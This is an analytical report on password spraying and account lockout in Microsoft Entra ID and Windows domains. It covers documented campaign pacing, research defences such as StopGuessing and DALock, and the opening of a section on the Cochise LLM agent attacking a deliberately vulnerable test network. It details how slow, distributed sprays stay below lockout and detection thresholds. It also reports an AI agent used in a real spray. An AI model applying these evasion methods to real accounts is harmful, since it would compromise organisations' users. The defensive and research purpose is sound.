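None of these counters does much against spraying, which succeeds when enough accounts use a common password. Entra ID tries to reduce the proportion of such accounts by rejecting common passwords when people choose them.

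Microsoft builds its global banned password list from the weak passwords it sees in attacks on Entra ID and does not publish the contents. When Microsoft announced the feature's public preview, the list held more than 500 common passwords and over a million variations of them (Microsoft, 2018). The list applies to every organisation, and administrators cannot turn it off. With a paid licence, they can add up to 1,000 terms of their own, such as product names and office locations.

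According to Microsoft, Entra ID checks a new password by first changing capitals to lower case and reversing common substitutions, so that "$" becomes "s" and "0" becomes "o". It then looks for the user's name, the organisation's name and banned terms, including near matches that differ by one character. Finally, it gives one point for each banned term and one for each remaining character, and the password needs at least five points.

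Suppose "contoso" and "blank" are both banned. "C0ntos0Blank12" becomes "contosoblank12", which has two banned terms and two other characters, so it scores 4 and fails even though it is 14 characters long. "ContoS0Bl@nkf9!" has the same two banned terms and three other characters, so it scores 5 and passes.

This scoring seems to let some predictable passwords through. Microsoft warned in its 2018 announcement that people who must change their passwords every quarter often combine a season or a sports team with the year. A banned word followed by a four-digit year scores 1 + 4 = 5, which is enough to pass unless the list also covers the year or the whole combination. Because the list is secret, outsiders cannot tell how often such passwords pass.

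Entra ID checks a password only when somebody changes or resets it, so a weak password set before the check began can stay in use for years. Microsoft has advised organisations to consider letting passwords never expire, because forced changes lead to predictable patterns. That is sensible for new passwords but leaves the old weak ones in place. Passwords changed in the organisation's own domain are not checked unless administrators install extra software on the domain controllers.

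Microsoft's global banned password list does not include passwords from public breaches, although NIST wants blocklists to cover compromised passwords as well as common ones. Microsoft argues that sprayers try only a few of the weakest passwords, so a short list based on real attacks is more useful than millions of leaked passwords. That argument is reasonable for spraying but does not apply to credential stuffing.

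Two sources suggest how much a spray can find without such a list. Microsoft's *Azure AD and ADFS best practices* (2018) put the share of accounts with the most common passwords at 0.5% to 1%, or 50 to 100 accounts in an organisation of 10,000. In *Advancing Password Spray Attack Detection*, Weinert (2020), then at Microsoft, gave a success rate of 1% for accounts without password protection but no figure for accounts with it, so it is unclear how much the protection helps.

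### What a single guess per account meets

If a sprayer tries one wrong password on an account, the unfamiliar count rises to 1, and the account stays open whether its threshold is 10 or 3. Microsoft's 2018 guidance claimed only that smart lockout stops "overzealous" sprays, and Weinert acknowledged that slow ones get past lockout. Slow sprayers may use thousands of IP addresses, and any one organisation might see only one or two failed logins a day. Entra ID has a separate detector that looks for the pattern across organisations.

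Entra ID also blocks logins from IP addresses with malicious activity, even if the password is right. It returns error code 50053 for these logins, the same code as for a locked account. An attacker who gets this error cannot be sure that the account is locked, and a defender who counts these errors in the logs will overestimate the number of lockouts.

Smart lockout does not stop a correct guess from an address that Entra ID does not block, and what happens next depends on whether the login requires a second factor. Microsoft is also moving users from passwords to passkeys, which are cryptographic keys on the user's device. Passkeys started to become the default in Entra ID on 1 September 2026, according to *Entra 🆔 News #165 → This week in Microsoft Entra* (Fernando and Fernando, 2026).

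Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker. The security company Huntress counted more than 81 million login attempts against its customers' Microsoft accounts between 12 and 26 June 2026, and at least 78 compromised accounts, or about one per million attempts (*No (Bad) CAP*, 2026). Huntress calls the campaign a password spray, but the attackers appeared to be using old username and password pairs from earlier breaches, which is closer to credential stuffing. An attacker needs only one try with a pair that still works, and the banned-password list does not stop it if the password is uncommon. On the worst day, the attackers got into accounts at 23 businesses. Eight had no multi-factor authentication policy, and the other 15 had one that did not cover these logins.

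## How human attackers paced their guesses: three documented campaigns

A guess budget is the most guesses a policy allows, but attackers may use far fewer or ignore the limit. In three state-backed campaigns, the reported pace ranged from 335 attempts an hour on one account to one attempt a day. Most of the figures come from Microsoft, which was one of the victims. It also runs the login service that the attackers targeted and can see attempts across many organisations.

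### Russian military intelligence, 2019–2021

From mid-2019 or earlier until early 2021, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to guess passwords at hundreds of organisations, mainly in the US and Europe. The targets included the US Defense Department, political parties, energy companies, universities and law firms. *Russian GRU Conducting Global Brute Force Campaign* (2021), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies the unit as 26165, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The unit aimed much of the guessing at Microsoft's cloud email and office service, but also attacked organisations' own email servers. It worked from a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that share work and that the operator can easily expand.

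The advisory calls all of this "brute force", a term it uses broadly to include spraying, and doesn't give the number of attempts per account. Microsoft had published such figures in September 2020 for a group it called Strontium, another name for the unit. The two reports probably describe the same operation, because the advisory cites Microsoft's post, the dates and targets overlap, and MITRE lists both the pace Microsoft reported and the cluster under APT28. However, neither report confirms that Microsoft was measuring the cluster's traffic.

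According to Microsoft, the group's software had two modes. In brute-force mode it made an average of 335 attempts an hour on each account, for hours or days. In password-spray mode it made about four an hour on each account, for days or weeks.

At 335 attempts an hour, the software guessed about every 11 seconds, which would lock an account with a threshold of 10 in under two minutes. The Windows 7 baseline, with its threshold of 50, allows only 196 attempts an hour. The fast mode could therefore run for long only against accounts with no lockout, which is the default for a Windows domain. Against other accounts, it had to succeed within the first few guesses. The software used about 200 internet addresses an hour for each account, or fewer than two attempts per address. This would get round a limit on each address but not an account lockout. The US and UK agencies recommended lockouts and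 lengthening delays for this kind of attack because they make it too slow to be feasible.

Four attempts an hour is 96 a day, half of the 192 that the Windows Server 2025 baseline allows and a ninth of the 864 allowed under the 2014 baseline. But staying below these limits on average does not guarantee that accounts stay unlocked, because each failure restarts the observation window. The spacing of the attempts therefore matters, and Microsoft did not publish it. With a threshold of 5 and a 30-minute window, one attempt every 15 minutes would lock an account after an hour unless its owner logged in during that hour, whereas four attempts together followed by a long pause would not.

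It is even less clear that the pace was slow enough to avoid lockouts on cloud accounts. Smart lockout has no documented time after which failures expire, and at four guesses an hour an account would reach ten different wrong passwords in two and a quarter hours. Microsoft's data centres still counted failures separately in 2020, so attackers whose attempts were spread across several of them would have had more guesses before a lockout. Even so, a spray that went on for weeks could have locked many accounts. Microsoft did not report how many accounts, if any, were locked.

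Microsoft's analysts began tracking the campaign in April 2020 and later traced it back to September 2019. By June 2020 the attackers had tried tens of thousands of accounts at more than 200 organisations. They used about 1,100 IP addresses, and nearly every spray attempt on an account came from a different one, so anyone looking for repeated failures from a single address would have found little.

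The attackers left other traces. Most of the addresses belonged to Tor, a service that hides where a connection comes from, and the attempts used a few blocks of addresses much more heavily than the rest. Microsoft published queries for finding failed logins from those blocks. According to the 2021 advisory, some attempts also carried cut-off versions of the text that normally identifies a browser. A defender could search for either sign across all accounts, even if each account had only a few failed logins.

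The guessing often failed. Over about two weeks ending on 3 September 2020, the attackers tried 6,912 accounts at 28 organisations and got into none of them. Elsewhere, according to the advisory, they used guessed passwords to log in to email servers and exploit flaws that only a logged-in user could reach. They also collected email through a service account (an account for a program, not a person) that had administrator rights over an organisation's cloud services.

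Both reports put multi-factor authentication first among their defences, though it was rare at the time. Microsoft noted in 2020 that fewer than 10% of users in its business accounts used it in a given month.

### Midnight Blizzard, 2023

In late 2023, a group from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into Microsoft's systems by password spraying. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and other companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the attackers chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each, to escape detection and avoid being blocked after too many failures. They guessed the password of an account without multi-factor authentication in an old test tenant (a tenant is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud).

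Microsoft has not published how many accounts the group tried, how many attempts it made on each, or the tenant's lockout threshold, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the allowed guesses the group used. Smart lockout's default threshold would have allowed up to nine different wrong passwords on an account without locking it.

Each password is less likely to work when an attacker tries it on only a few accounts. The attacker can make up for this by continuing for longer, and Microsoft reports that the group's evasion let it keep going until it succeeded. The choice of accounts may also have helped. People probably set weaker passwords on test accounts than on their own, and an unused account has no owner to notice a lockout.

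The attackers also sent their attempts through residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet addresses. The addresses changed so often that Microsoft considered it infeasible to detect the group from a list of them. However, Microsoft expected the proxies to trigger more of Entra ID's unusual-login alerts, because an attacker cannot easily match a user's normal location and network.

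The lockout policy no longer affected the attack once the attackers had guessed the password. They used the test account to take over an old test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then created more applications, gave them access to mailboxes and read employees' email. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. Its investigators used what they already knew about the group's methods to identify the group's activity in the logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface through which programs read mailboxes.

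The clearest evidence came from what the attackers did with their access, not from the failed logins. Entra ID's own password-spray alert is similarly limited because it triggers only after a spray has succeeded, so it can shorten the time an intruder has but cannot prevent the first login.

Microsoft said that its rules would require multi-factor authentication if it set up the same tenant today. An organisation that protects its main accounts well can still have an old tenant or a forgotten application that connects to them, and the lockout threshold on the main accounts does not protect that tenant or application.

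### CovertNetwork-1658, 2023–2024

The slowest of the three campaigns used hijacked routers in homes and small offices, most of them made by TP-Link. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes the sprays, which the company had observed since August 2023. An attacker in China had taken over the routers and sent login attempts through them. Microsoft calls the network CovertNetwork-1658, and it is also known as Quad7. On average, about 8,000 devices were active at a time, and about 1,600 of them (20%) were spraying.

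In about 80% of cases, the network made only one attempt per account per day. The Windows Server 2025 baseline allows 192 times as many, and the 2014 baseline allows 864 times as many. Even a threshold of 2 with a 15-minute window would not lock an account at one attempt per day.

A lockout counter records such an attempt the same way it records an employee's typing error. Microsoft warned that monitoring for several failures on one account, or from one address, would not detect the activity. The attackers rotated through thousands of routers on ordinary home or office connections, and each router stayed in the network for about 90 days on average. Blocking the addresses seen last month would therefore miss many of the current ones and might shut out the routers' owners.

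A counter that never expires would work slightly better than one that does. NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failures would stop an attacker making one guess a day on an unused account after 100 days, and one making four an hour, as the Russian group did, after about 25 hours. Against one guess a day, the limit would mainly protect idle accounts, because regular logins reset the count. Disabling idle accounts, as Microsoft advises, is simpler.

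Guessing this slowly limits how many passwords attackers can try on each account. Trying the thousand most common passwords would take 2.7 years at one a day, compared with about ten days at four an hour. An attacker who makes one guess per account per day therefore has to target many accounts. In an organisation with 10,000 accounts, that rate still allows 10,000 guesses a day.

Microsoft has not published how many accounts the network tried or how many it got into. It did observe Storm-0940, a Chinese group active since at least 2021, using passwords from the network to begin numerous break-ins. In some cases, Storm-0940 used a password on the same day the network obtained it, so a weekly review of login logs would usually come too late to prevent the break-in. Microsoft took the same-day use as evidence that the two sets of operators worked closely together.

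The company advised organisations to reset the password of every account that a spray targets. This is manageable if the attackers choose a few accounts, but if they try everyone once, following the advice means resetting every password in the organisation, even though the attack may have found none of them.

Microsoft did not explain how it first connected the scattered attempts to the routers. Other researchers were studying the devices, and the security companies Sekoia and Team Cymru published reports in July and August 2024. The number of available routers then fell steeply until late October. Microsoft believed that the operators were still active and were acquiring new devices that would not match the published descriptions. Publicity seems to have disrupted the network for at least a few months, which no lockout setting could have done.

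### Why attackers stayed so far below the limit

The table compares each published pace with two of Microsoft's baselines for Windows domains. The campaigns mostly targeted cloud accounts, which have no equivalent daily budget, so the comparison shows only the rough scale.

| Campaign | Attempts per account per day | Compared with the 2025 baseline (192) | Compared with the 2014 baseline (864) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
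| Russian military intelligence, brute-force mode | 8,040 | 42 times | 9 times |
| Russian military intelligence, spray mode | 96 | 50% | 11% |
| Midnight Blizzard | not published | unknown | unknown |
| CovertNetwork-1658, about 80% of cases | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

CovertNetwork-1658's operators could have made over a hundred times as many guesses against a domain with either baseline without causing lockouts, so avoiding lockouts alone doesn't explain their pace. Microsoft states a reason only for Midnight Blizzard, which wanted to avoid detection as well as lockouts. The other attackers' motives can only be inferred, but several are plausible.

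An outsider usually cannot see the lockout policy. The threshold might be 3 or 50, administrators might have a stricter one, and the account owner's typing errors might already have used some of the allowed attempts. One guess per account per day is safe under almost any policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one applies.

A lockout also attracts attention. An employee who can't log in calls the help desk, and after a hundred such calls in one morning the security team would know something was wrong. Many monitoring systems raise an alert after a run of failed logins too short to lock the account. Attackers who want to read email for months have good reason to stay below the alert threshold too.

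Attackers may also lose little by going slowly. They try the most popular passwords first, so each later password is likely to match fewer accounts. Five hundred more guesses at the same account may be worth less than one guess at each of 500 new accounts.

Microsoft has described "low and slow" sprays as a growing practice among sophisticated groups, including the two Russian ones. Some groups change their IP address and the software they appear to be using with every attempt, and are willing to continue at a very low rate for months or years. Existing tools may catch individual attempts, but analysts find it hard to link them to a single campaign.

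Researchers can only report campaigns that somebody noticed, and slower or smaller ones are less likely to be noticed, so the published cases are not a fair sample of all spraying. The typical pace of successful state-backed sprays could be even lower than these figures suggest.

### Campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The recent campaigns show no general move towards faster or slower guessing. Some attackers have acquired far more addresses, and many now try passwords from earlier breaches, which takes only one attempt per account.

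In 2025 the security company SecurityScorecard reported a spraying campaign against Microsoft 365 that used stolen credentials. ITPro's *Hackers are on a huge Microsoft 365 password spraying spree* reports that the campaign's control servers communicated with more than 130,000 hijacked devices in four hours. This is about 16 times the average size of CovertNetwork-1658, though the two companies measured different things and the devices may not all have been guessing at once. With so many devices, an attacker can make many attempts without any one address standing out.

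That same year, Proofpoint, another security company, found attackers using a legitimate penetration-testing tool to spray Entra ID accounts. The attackers targeted more than 80,000 accounts and compromised a few, according to TechRadar's *Over 80,000 Microsoft Entra ID accounts hit by password spraying attacks*.

The same tool appeared again in September 2026. Proofpoint's *Spraying in the Andes* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 5,700 accounts in 28 tenants. The Hacker News' *TeamFiltration Campaign Compromises Seven Microsoft 365 Accounts Using Default Passwords* (2026) reports that the seven compromised accounts, about 0.12% of those targeted, were service accounts that still had default passwords. A default password can work on the first attempt, so a lower lockout threshold would not have helped. In their 2021 advisory, the US and UK agencies had recommended that organisations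 change all default passwords.

Check Point's *Iran-nexus Password Spray Campaign Targeting Cloud Environments* (2026) reports three waves of password spraying, on 3, 13 and 23 March 2026, against more than 300 organisations in Israel and more than 25 in the United Arab Emirates. Municipalities were the main target. Some were in cities that Iranian missiles had hit that month, and Check Point suspects that the attackers wanted information about the damage. The company attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to an Iranian actor.

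A ten-day gap would clear the failure count under any usual domain policy. But Check Point does not say how many times the group tried each account within a wave, so the gaps alone do not show that it avoided lockouts. Check Point recommends looking for a single IP address that fails to log in to many different accounts. That is sensible, but the company also reports that the attackers used many addresses and changed them often, so the search would probably catch only part of such a spray.

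The campaign Huntress followed in June 2026 began with an enormous number of attempts and later spread them more thinly across addresses. After the attackers' internet provider cut them off, they moved to other providers. By mid-July they were making about 1.5 million attempts a day from roughly 12,800 addresses, with about 900 attempts from each over the period. Huntress calls this "low and slow" and thinks it was probably an attempt to avoid detection. The pace was slow only per address, and Huntress does not report the pace per account.

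A campaign with a large total can also look small to each victim. Huntress estimated that the volume of such attacks on its customers had risen more than 155-fold in six months, but the median customer saw 804 failed attempts a month, or about 27 a day across the whole organisation. The Windows Server 2025 baseline would allow seven times that daily number on a single account.

Huntress advises defenders not to prioritise customers by the number of attempts, because the most heavily sprayed organisations were the least often compromised. It is better to look first for accounts where the attacker had a valid password. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) would have stopped many of those logins, but several businesses required it only for certain applications or for administrators. Others did not require it from trusted locations, and a database error made the attackers' addresses appear to be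 in the US. Two had left the MFA rule in a test mode that records what it would have done without enforcing it.

Some state-backed attackers also remain noisy. Storm-0940, the group that used passwords from the one-a-day router network in 2024, sprayed 327 accounts with the help of an AI agent in October 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* that the group made more than 151,000 failed attempts, that lockouts accounted for nearly 98% of the activity, and that no login succeeded. The Russian unit's software could already switch between slow and fast guessing in 2020, so an attacker who runs a noisy campaign may also be able to run a quiet one.

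### How authorised testers handle lockout

Penetration testers have the customer's permission, so they can ask for the lockout policy. Before internal tests, Sophos asks for the lockout values that apply to the accounts it will test. If a customer is not sure whether a fine-grained policy overrides the domain's settings, Sophos asks for both sets of values. It tells customers that use only Entra ID to contact the person leading the test, who confirms how smart lockout will affect the test.

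A customer can also answer that the threshold is 0. Sophos accepts this and doesn't ask for the other two settings. The answer is still useful because it shows that an attacker inside the network would have no limit on guesses either.

The figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Sophos's form gives sample values of 5 attempts, a 30-minute observation window and a lockout lasting 10 minutes or indefinitely. Windows would reject a 30-minute window with a 10-minute lockout, because the window cannot be longer than the lockout. A customer who reports both numbers has probably misread one or copied them from different policies.

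A tester who knows the lockout policy can work much closer to the limit than a cautious intruder would. With a threshold of 5, a tester could make two or three guesses per round and still leave room for the owner's mistakes. A test also usually lasts only days or weeks, whereas Midnight Blizzard could continue until something worked. A test that locks nobody out may therefore still produce many more failures per account than CovertNetwork-1658 did. Detecting such a test doesn't show that a security team would notice one guess per account per day. To find out, the customer would have to ask for a much slower test.

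An organisation can also test its passwords directly. In 2020 Microsoft recommended a simulator in its email security product that tried one chosen password on as many of the organisation's users as the administrator wanted. Administrators could see how many users had that password and then add it to their list of banned passwords.

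## Proposals and systems that count passwords as well as accounts

An organisation that watches only for lockouts will miss a spray that stays below the lockout threshold. If one common password fails once on each of 9,990 accounts in a Windows domain, the domain controllers log 9,990 failures, as event 4771 for Kerberos logins and event 4776 for NTLM. They log no event 4740, which marks a lockout, so an alert based on a burst of 4740 events never triggers.

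Entra ID's sign-in log has the same gap. It normally records a wrong password as error 50126, with the account name, time, IP address and browser. Guessing once per account produces many of these errors, each of which looks like an employee's typing mistake, rather than the 50053 errors that a locked account produces.

Neither log contains the password, for good reason. As *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) points out, anyone who stole a log of submitted passwords could get into every account. But without passwords, the records that defenders search lack the clearest sign of a spray, which is the same wrong password tried on many accounts. Defenders have to infer the spray from other signs, such as failed logins to many accounts from one IP address or an unusually high total of failures.

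How well a rule for blocking IP addresses works depends on the attacker. Herley and Schechter compare a rule that blocks an address after ten consecutive failed logins with one that blocks it when fewer than half of its last 100 attempts succeed. Either rule might work well for a university in Florida against an attacker with no US addresses, but much less well against a student who has infected computers on campus. Even with full logs, the university could not work out which rule was better, because it could not tell which failures were attacks.

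### Estimating how much login traffic is an attack

Herley and Schechter propose a way to estimate the number of guesses from two totals, successful logins (L) and failed ones (F), without identifying any individual guess. They assume that honest users fail at a steady rate p, because millions of people make typing errors independently of one another. They also assume that guessers hardly ever succeed. The number of failures due to attackers is then about

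F − c × L, where c = p ÷ (1 − p).

Here c is the number of failures by honest users for each successful login. If 7% of honest users' login attempts fail, c is about 0.075. A service with 1 million successful logins and 275,000 failures would then have had about 75,000 failures by honest users and 200,000 guesses.

To find c, the service divides its logins into large groups, for example by account, address range or browser version. Attackers' guesses can only raise a group's ratio of failures to successes, so the lowest ratio is the best estimate of c. The method works well if attackers have left at least one group alone. If a service selects accounts because they had few failures on one day, it has to measure c on later days, because some of those accounts will have had few failures by chance.

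The groups have to be large because the margin of error shrinks as the number of login attempts grows. With a true failure rate of 7%, the margin is about 0.16 percentage points for 100,000 attempts and 0.016 points for 10 million. By the same formula, an organisation with 10,000 attempts a day has a margin of about 0.5 points, or 50 attempts. It would easily notice a spray that reached all 10,000 accounts in one day, but 50 guesses a day could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

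Knowing the share of attack traffic also helps in judging a single failed login. In an example with invented numbers, Herley and Schechter suppose that 97% of an attacker's guesses are among the 100 most common passwords, compared with 0.5% for honest users. An attacker's failed attempt is then 194 times as likely as an honest user's to use one of those passwords. If there are 0.42 malicious attempts for every honest one, the odds are about 81 to 1 that a failure with such a password was an attack. If there is one malicious attempt for every thousand honest ones, the odds are about 5 to 1 that it was an honest mistake. A fixed rule such as "three strikes" ignores the malicious share, which Herley and Schechter expect to vary at one service from perhaps 1% to 50%.

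The paper calculates how a mistake in one step would affect the result, but it does not test the method on real login records. If a service estimated the honest failure rate at 8.26% when it was really 7%, the method's results would be poor where attack traffic was light but accurate where it made up about 10% or more of the total. The errors tend to count attack traffic as honest, so the method would most easily miss a light spray.

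People also mistype passwords more often on touchscreens, so a service needs a separate estimate for phones. The assumption that guessers rarely succeed may not hold for credential stuffing, though it would have held for the campaign Huntress measured in June 2026, which compromised one account per million attempts.

### StopGuessing

A login server briefly holds each submitted password while checking it. In *StopGuessing*, Tian, Herley and Schechter (2018) designed a system that uses the password to judge the IP address it came from. Many existing tools block an address after a set number of failures and treat all failures alike. StopGuessing gives each address a penalty score, which rises more when the wrong password is one that attackers often guess and less when it is a likely typing error. Repeating the same wrong password on the same account adds nothing, much as in smart lockout. The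 score halves every 12 hours, so an address can recover after an attacker stops using it.

The limit for the score depends on the password. Suppose an address has a score of 5, and the limit is 3 for commonly guessed passwords and 20 for others. The server blocks an attacker at that address who correctly guesses a common password, but lets in an employee who shares the address and has an unusual password. The server sets the limit from the password just entered, so it does not need a list of accounts with weak passwords, which would be very useful to a thief. The limit only affects logins where the entered password is correct, and is therefore the account's own password.

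The main objection to any such system is that storing data about wrong passwords is dangerous. Many wrong passwords are one letter away from the right one, and others are the right password for a different account. StopGuessing therefore counts wrong passwords with a binomial ladder filter. Schechter and Herley designed this filter to identify frequent values while keeping rare ones private (*The Binomial Ladder Frequency Filter and its Applications to Shared Secrets*, 2018).

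The filter is a long row of ones and zeros, and each password corresponds to several positions in it. When a password fails, the filter changes one of that password's positions to 1 and an unrelated position to 0. A password that fails repeatedly fills its positions with ones, while a rare one sets very few, and other people's failures soon change those back to 0. In one illustration, the filter detects passwords that make up more than one in a million failures and ignores those that make up less than one in 50 million.

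To recognise typing errors, the server has to compare the wrong password with the right one, which it does not store. StopGuessing therefore encrypts recent wrong passwords so that only the account's correct password can decrypt them. When the user next logs in successfully, the server decrypts the earlier attempts, reduces the penalty for any near misses and deletes them. Someone who stole the database would have to crack the user's password before they could read the mistakes.

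Tian and colleagues tested the system on 5 million simulated accounts, with passwords drawn from a breach of the website RockYou. Each attacking address made about 1,000 guesses over a week. When the simulated site also banned the 10,000 most common passwords, attackers got into fewer than 20 accounts, and the system wrongly blocked the users of fewer than 100 accounts. The ban could cut the attackers' success about a hundredfold even with simple address blocking.

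The two most useful techniques were ignoring repeated passwords and giving stronger protection to accounts whose passwords were commonly guessed. Raising an address's score for guesses of common passwords helped less and sometimes made results worse, because it also penalized honest users behind the same address. Attackers could evade the filter by dropping each password after 25 tries, but they then quickly used up the popular passwords and got into less than a thousandth as many accounts.

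StopGuessing is weaker against an attacker with a huge supply of addresses. An address with no earlier failures has no penalties, so a correct first guess from it will normally succeed. Each address in the Huntress campaign made about 900 attempts. A provider that saw them all would have plenty of evidence, but a single business might have seen only a few. Tian and colleagues published their code and simulator, but they report results only from simulations.

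### DALock

*DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2022) still locks individual accounts, but wrong guesses count for more when the password guessed is popular. It keeps two counts for each account. The first is the usual number of consecutive failures, with a limit of 10 in most of the paper's tests. The second, the "hit count", adds up the estimated share of users who have chosen each wrong password. The account locks when either count reaches its limit.

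Suppose the hit-count limit is 0.1%. A wrong guess at a password that 0.04% of users have chosen uses up 40% of the limit, so the third such guess locks the account. An employee who mistypes an unusual password might enter something that only one user in ten million would choose, which adds 0.00001% to the count, or a ten-thousandth of the limit. The employee could make nine such mistakes, log in on the tenth try, and still have more than 99.9% of the limit left.

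A successful login resets the count of consecutive failures but not the hit count, so DALock handles the slowest sprays better than an ordinary counter does. With a normal threshold of 10, one guess a day will never lock an account whose owner logs in every morning. DALock would lock that account on the third day if each guess were a password as popular as the one in the example.

DALock needs to know how popular each password is. Schechter, Herley and Mitzenmacher (2010), in *Popularity is Everything*, had already proposed keeping a compact table of users' choices and refusing any new password that too many people had picked. Blocki and Zhang use a similar table of about 20 megabytes and add random noise to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the table can reveal about any one user's password. Blocki and Zhang note that StopGuessing's filter has no such formal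 guarantee. Their guarantee applies if a thief takes one copy of the table. It doesn't apply if an intruder watches the table change, but such an intruder could probably read passwords as users typed them.

They recommend the table for organisations with at least 300,000 users. For smaller ones, which have too little data, they recommend zxcvbn, a program that estimates password strength without any records of users' choices. Such programs tend to underestimate how many people choose a password based on the name of the service, and an attacker could exploit that.

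The researchers simulated a million users for 180 days, with mistakes in about 7.5% of login attempts. They assumed the attacker knew exactly how popular each password was and when each user would log in. The table shows results for two sets of leaked passwords. The researchers counted unwanted lockouts in separate runs with no attacker.

| Leaked passwords | Lockout rule | Accounts the attacker got into | Unwanted lockouts |
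|---|---|---:|---:|
| CSDN, no banned passwords | 3 strikes | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| CSDN, no banned passwords | DALock | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| bfield, top 1,000 banned | 3 strikes | 0.54% | about 4% |
| bfield, top 1,000 banned | DALock | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The simulated three-strike rule resets its count of failed logins only after a successful login. The Windows Server 2025 baseline also has a threshold of 3, but it resets the count after 15 minutes, so an attacker would get many more guesses than in the simulation.

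A serious drawback of DALock is that an attack can lock many users out. In the RockYou data, 0.89% of users had the most common password. With a hit-count limit of 0.1% and no banned passwords, one wrong guess at that password locks an account. An attacker who tried it once on each of 10,000 accounts would get into about 89 and lock the other 9,911. With an ordinary threshold of 10 wrong guesses, the attacker would get into the same 89 but lock none. Banning the most popular passwords reduces the problem, because a wrong guess at any of the remaining ones uses up less of the limit.

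Blocki and Zhang suggest that a service could ask for a CAPTCHA or an email confirmation instead of locking the account. It could also keep a separate budget for each combination of account and IP address. The owner could then usually still log in, but an attacker with a botnet would get a new budget with every new address. DALock can tell users that their account is locked, but StopGuessing has to reply that the password is wrong even when it is right, so that a guesser learns nothing. This could confuse an honest user.

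Blocki and Zhang tested DALock only in simulation and did not model attackers who know personal details about a user. A large service would also have to keep both counts consistent across many login servers, as Microsoft had to do for smart lockout.

### Microsoft's password-spray detection

Microsoft counts passwords in a live service, Entra ID, which compares the hashes of wrong passwords across millions of tenants, as Weinert explained in October 2020. Failures are normally spread evenly over many hashes. During a spray, one hash has far more failures than the rest because hundreds of thousands of usernames at many organisations fail with the same password. Spreading the attempts over millions of IP addresses would defeat a system like StopGuessing, but it does not hide this pattern.

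Microsoft's original detector applied a fixed rule to this pattern and led to notifications of hundreds of thousands of attacks a month. In 2020 the company added a machine-learning model that also considers an address's reputation and whether the login is unusual for the account. Weinert reported that 98% of the accounts the model flagged as compromised really were, a measure called precision. The model's recall, the share of all compromised accounts that it finds, was twice that of the old rule.

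Weinert did not give the recall itself. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, a doubling means the old rule missed at least half of the compromised accounts. The new model could have raised recall from 45% to 90%, or from 10% to 20%, and an organisation would need to know the actual figure before treating the absence of an alert as reassuring.

Weinert's post also leaves unclear how Microsoft determined which accounts were compromised and how it checked the results. Herley and Schechter argue that nobody can reliably label login attempts as honest or malicious, even with unlimited staff to review them. They also warn that a model trained on past attacks can fail when attackers change their methods. Microsoft does have more evidence than most, including what happens in an account after the login.

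An organisation cannot easily build the same detector for itself. It sees only its own failed logins, including those in its Active Directory domain, and its logs do not contain the password hashes. Many websites lack basic protection. Herley and Schechter cite a 2018 study of 182 sites, of which 131 had no limit on guessing or one that was easy to evade.

Someone still has to act on an accurate alert. In a comment on Weinert's post, John Joyner asked whether customers could do anything about the alert besides checking their rules on passwords and multi-factor authentication. His security team passed the alert on to each customer a few times and then suppressed it to avoid alert fatigue. Suppressing an alert this precise seems risky, because the attacker very probably has the account's password. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker with the password can send the user repeated login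 prompts until the user approves one. Resetting the password stops these prompts, so it is worth doing even if multi-factor authentication has kept the attacker out so far.

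## The Cochise experiment: an AI agent in a Windows test network with lockouts

An AI agent's wrong password guesses in a Windows domain count toward lockout just as a human attacker's do. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) let an agent attack a test network in which accounts could lock. They mainly tested whether it could break in, but they also describe how it tried to avoid lockouts and what it did when an account locked.

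Happe and Cito work at TU Wien, a university in Vienna. Their agent, Cochise, carried out an assumed-breach test. In this kind of test, the tester starts with a computer inside the network because the customer expects an attacker to get that far eventually. The tester then tries to take over accounts, ideally including one that controls the whole domain.

The first version of the paper reports six runs from January 2025 with a pair of OpenAI models. The version that Happe and Cito published in a software engineering journal in August 2025 compares five model configurations, and the six-run figures describe only one of them.

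### GOAD and its lockout settings

The target was Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public, deliberately vulnerable Windows test network that the security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains. It has three domains, each with its own domain controller, and two other servers. The user accounts are named after Game of Thrones characters, and scheduled programs imitate employees' network traffic. The network's many weaknesses include reused passwords, passwords left in files and excessive permissions.

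Cochise worked from a separate Linux machine with a standard collection of hacking tools. It had no working account at the start, but Happe and Cito gave it a list of likely usernames, like one an attacker might compile from public sources.

Microsoft's default domain policy leaves lockout off, so GOAD's builders presumably turned it on deliberately. The first version of the paper does not give the settings. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports a later GOAD test in which an agent read the lockout settings of one of the domains. The threshold was 5, and the observation window and lockout duration were both 30 minutes.

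These values need checking against GOAD's own configuration files, because dos Santos's description of the network does not match Happe and Cito's. For example, dos Santos puts the user samwell.tarly in the parent domain, but Cochise found it in the child domain.

If the values are right, an attacker can make four wrong guesses at an account in each half-hour, or 16 in a two-hour run, without locking it. With a five-minute window, the same threshold would allow 96 guesses in the same two hours.

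### The planner and the executor

Cochise divides the work between two models. The planner, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, decides what to do. The executor, GPT-4o, runs commands on the Linux machine. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The planner updates its plan, a nested list of tasks and findings.
2. It picks the most promising task and writes out the background that the executor needs, such as usernames and passwords found so far.
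3. The executor runs commands and reads the results for up to ten rounds, correcting its own errors where it can.
4. The executor returns a summary and a full record of its commands and their output. The scaffold then erases the executor's history, so the next task starts with a blank one.

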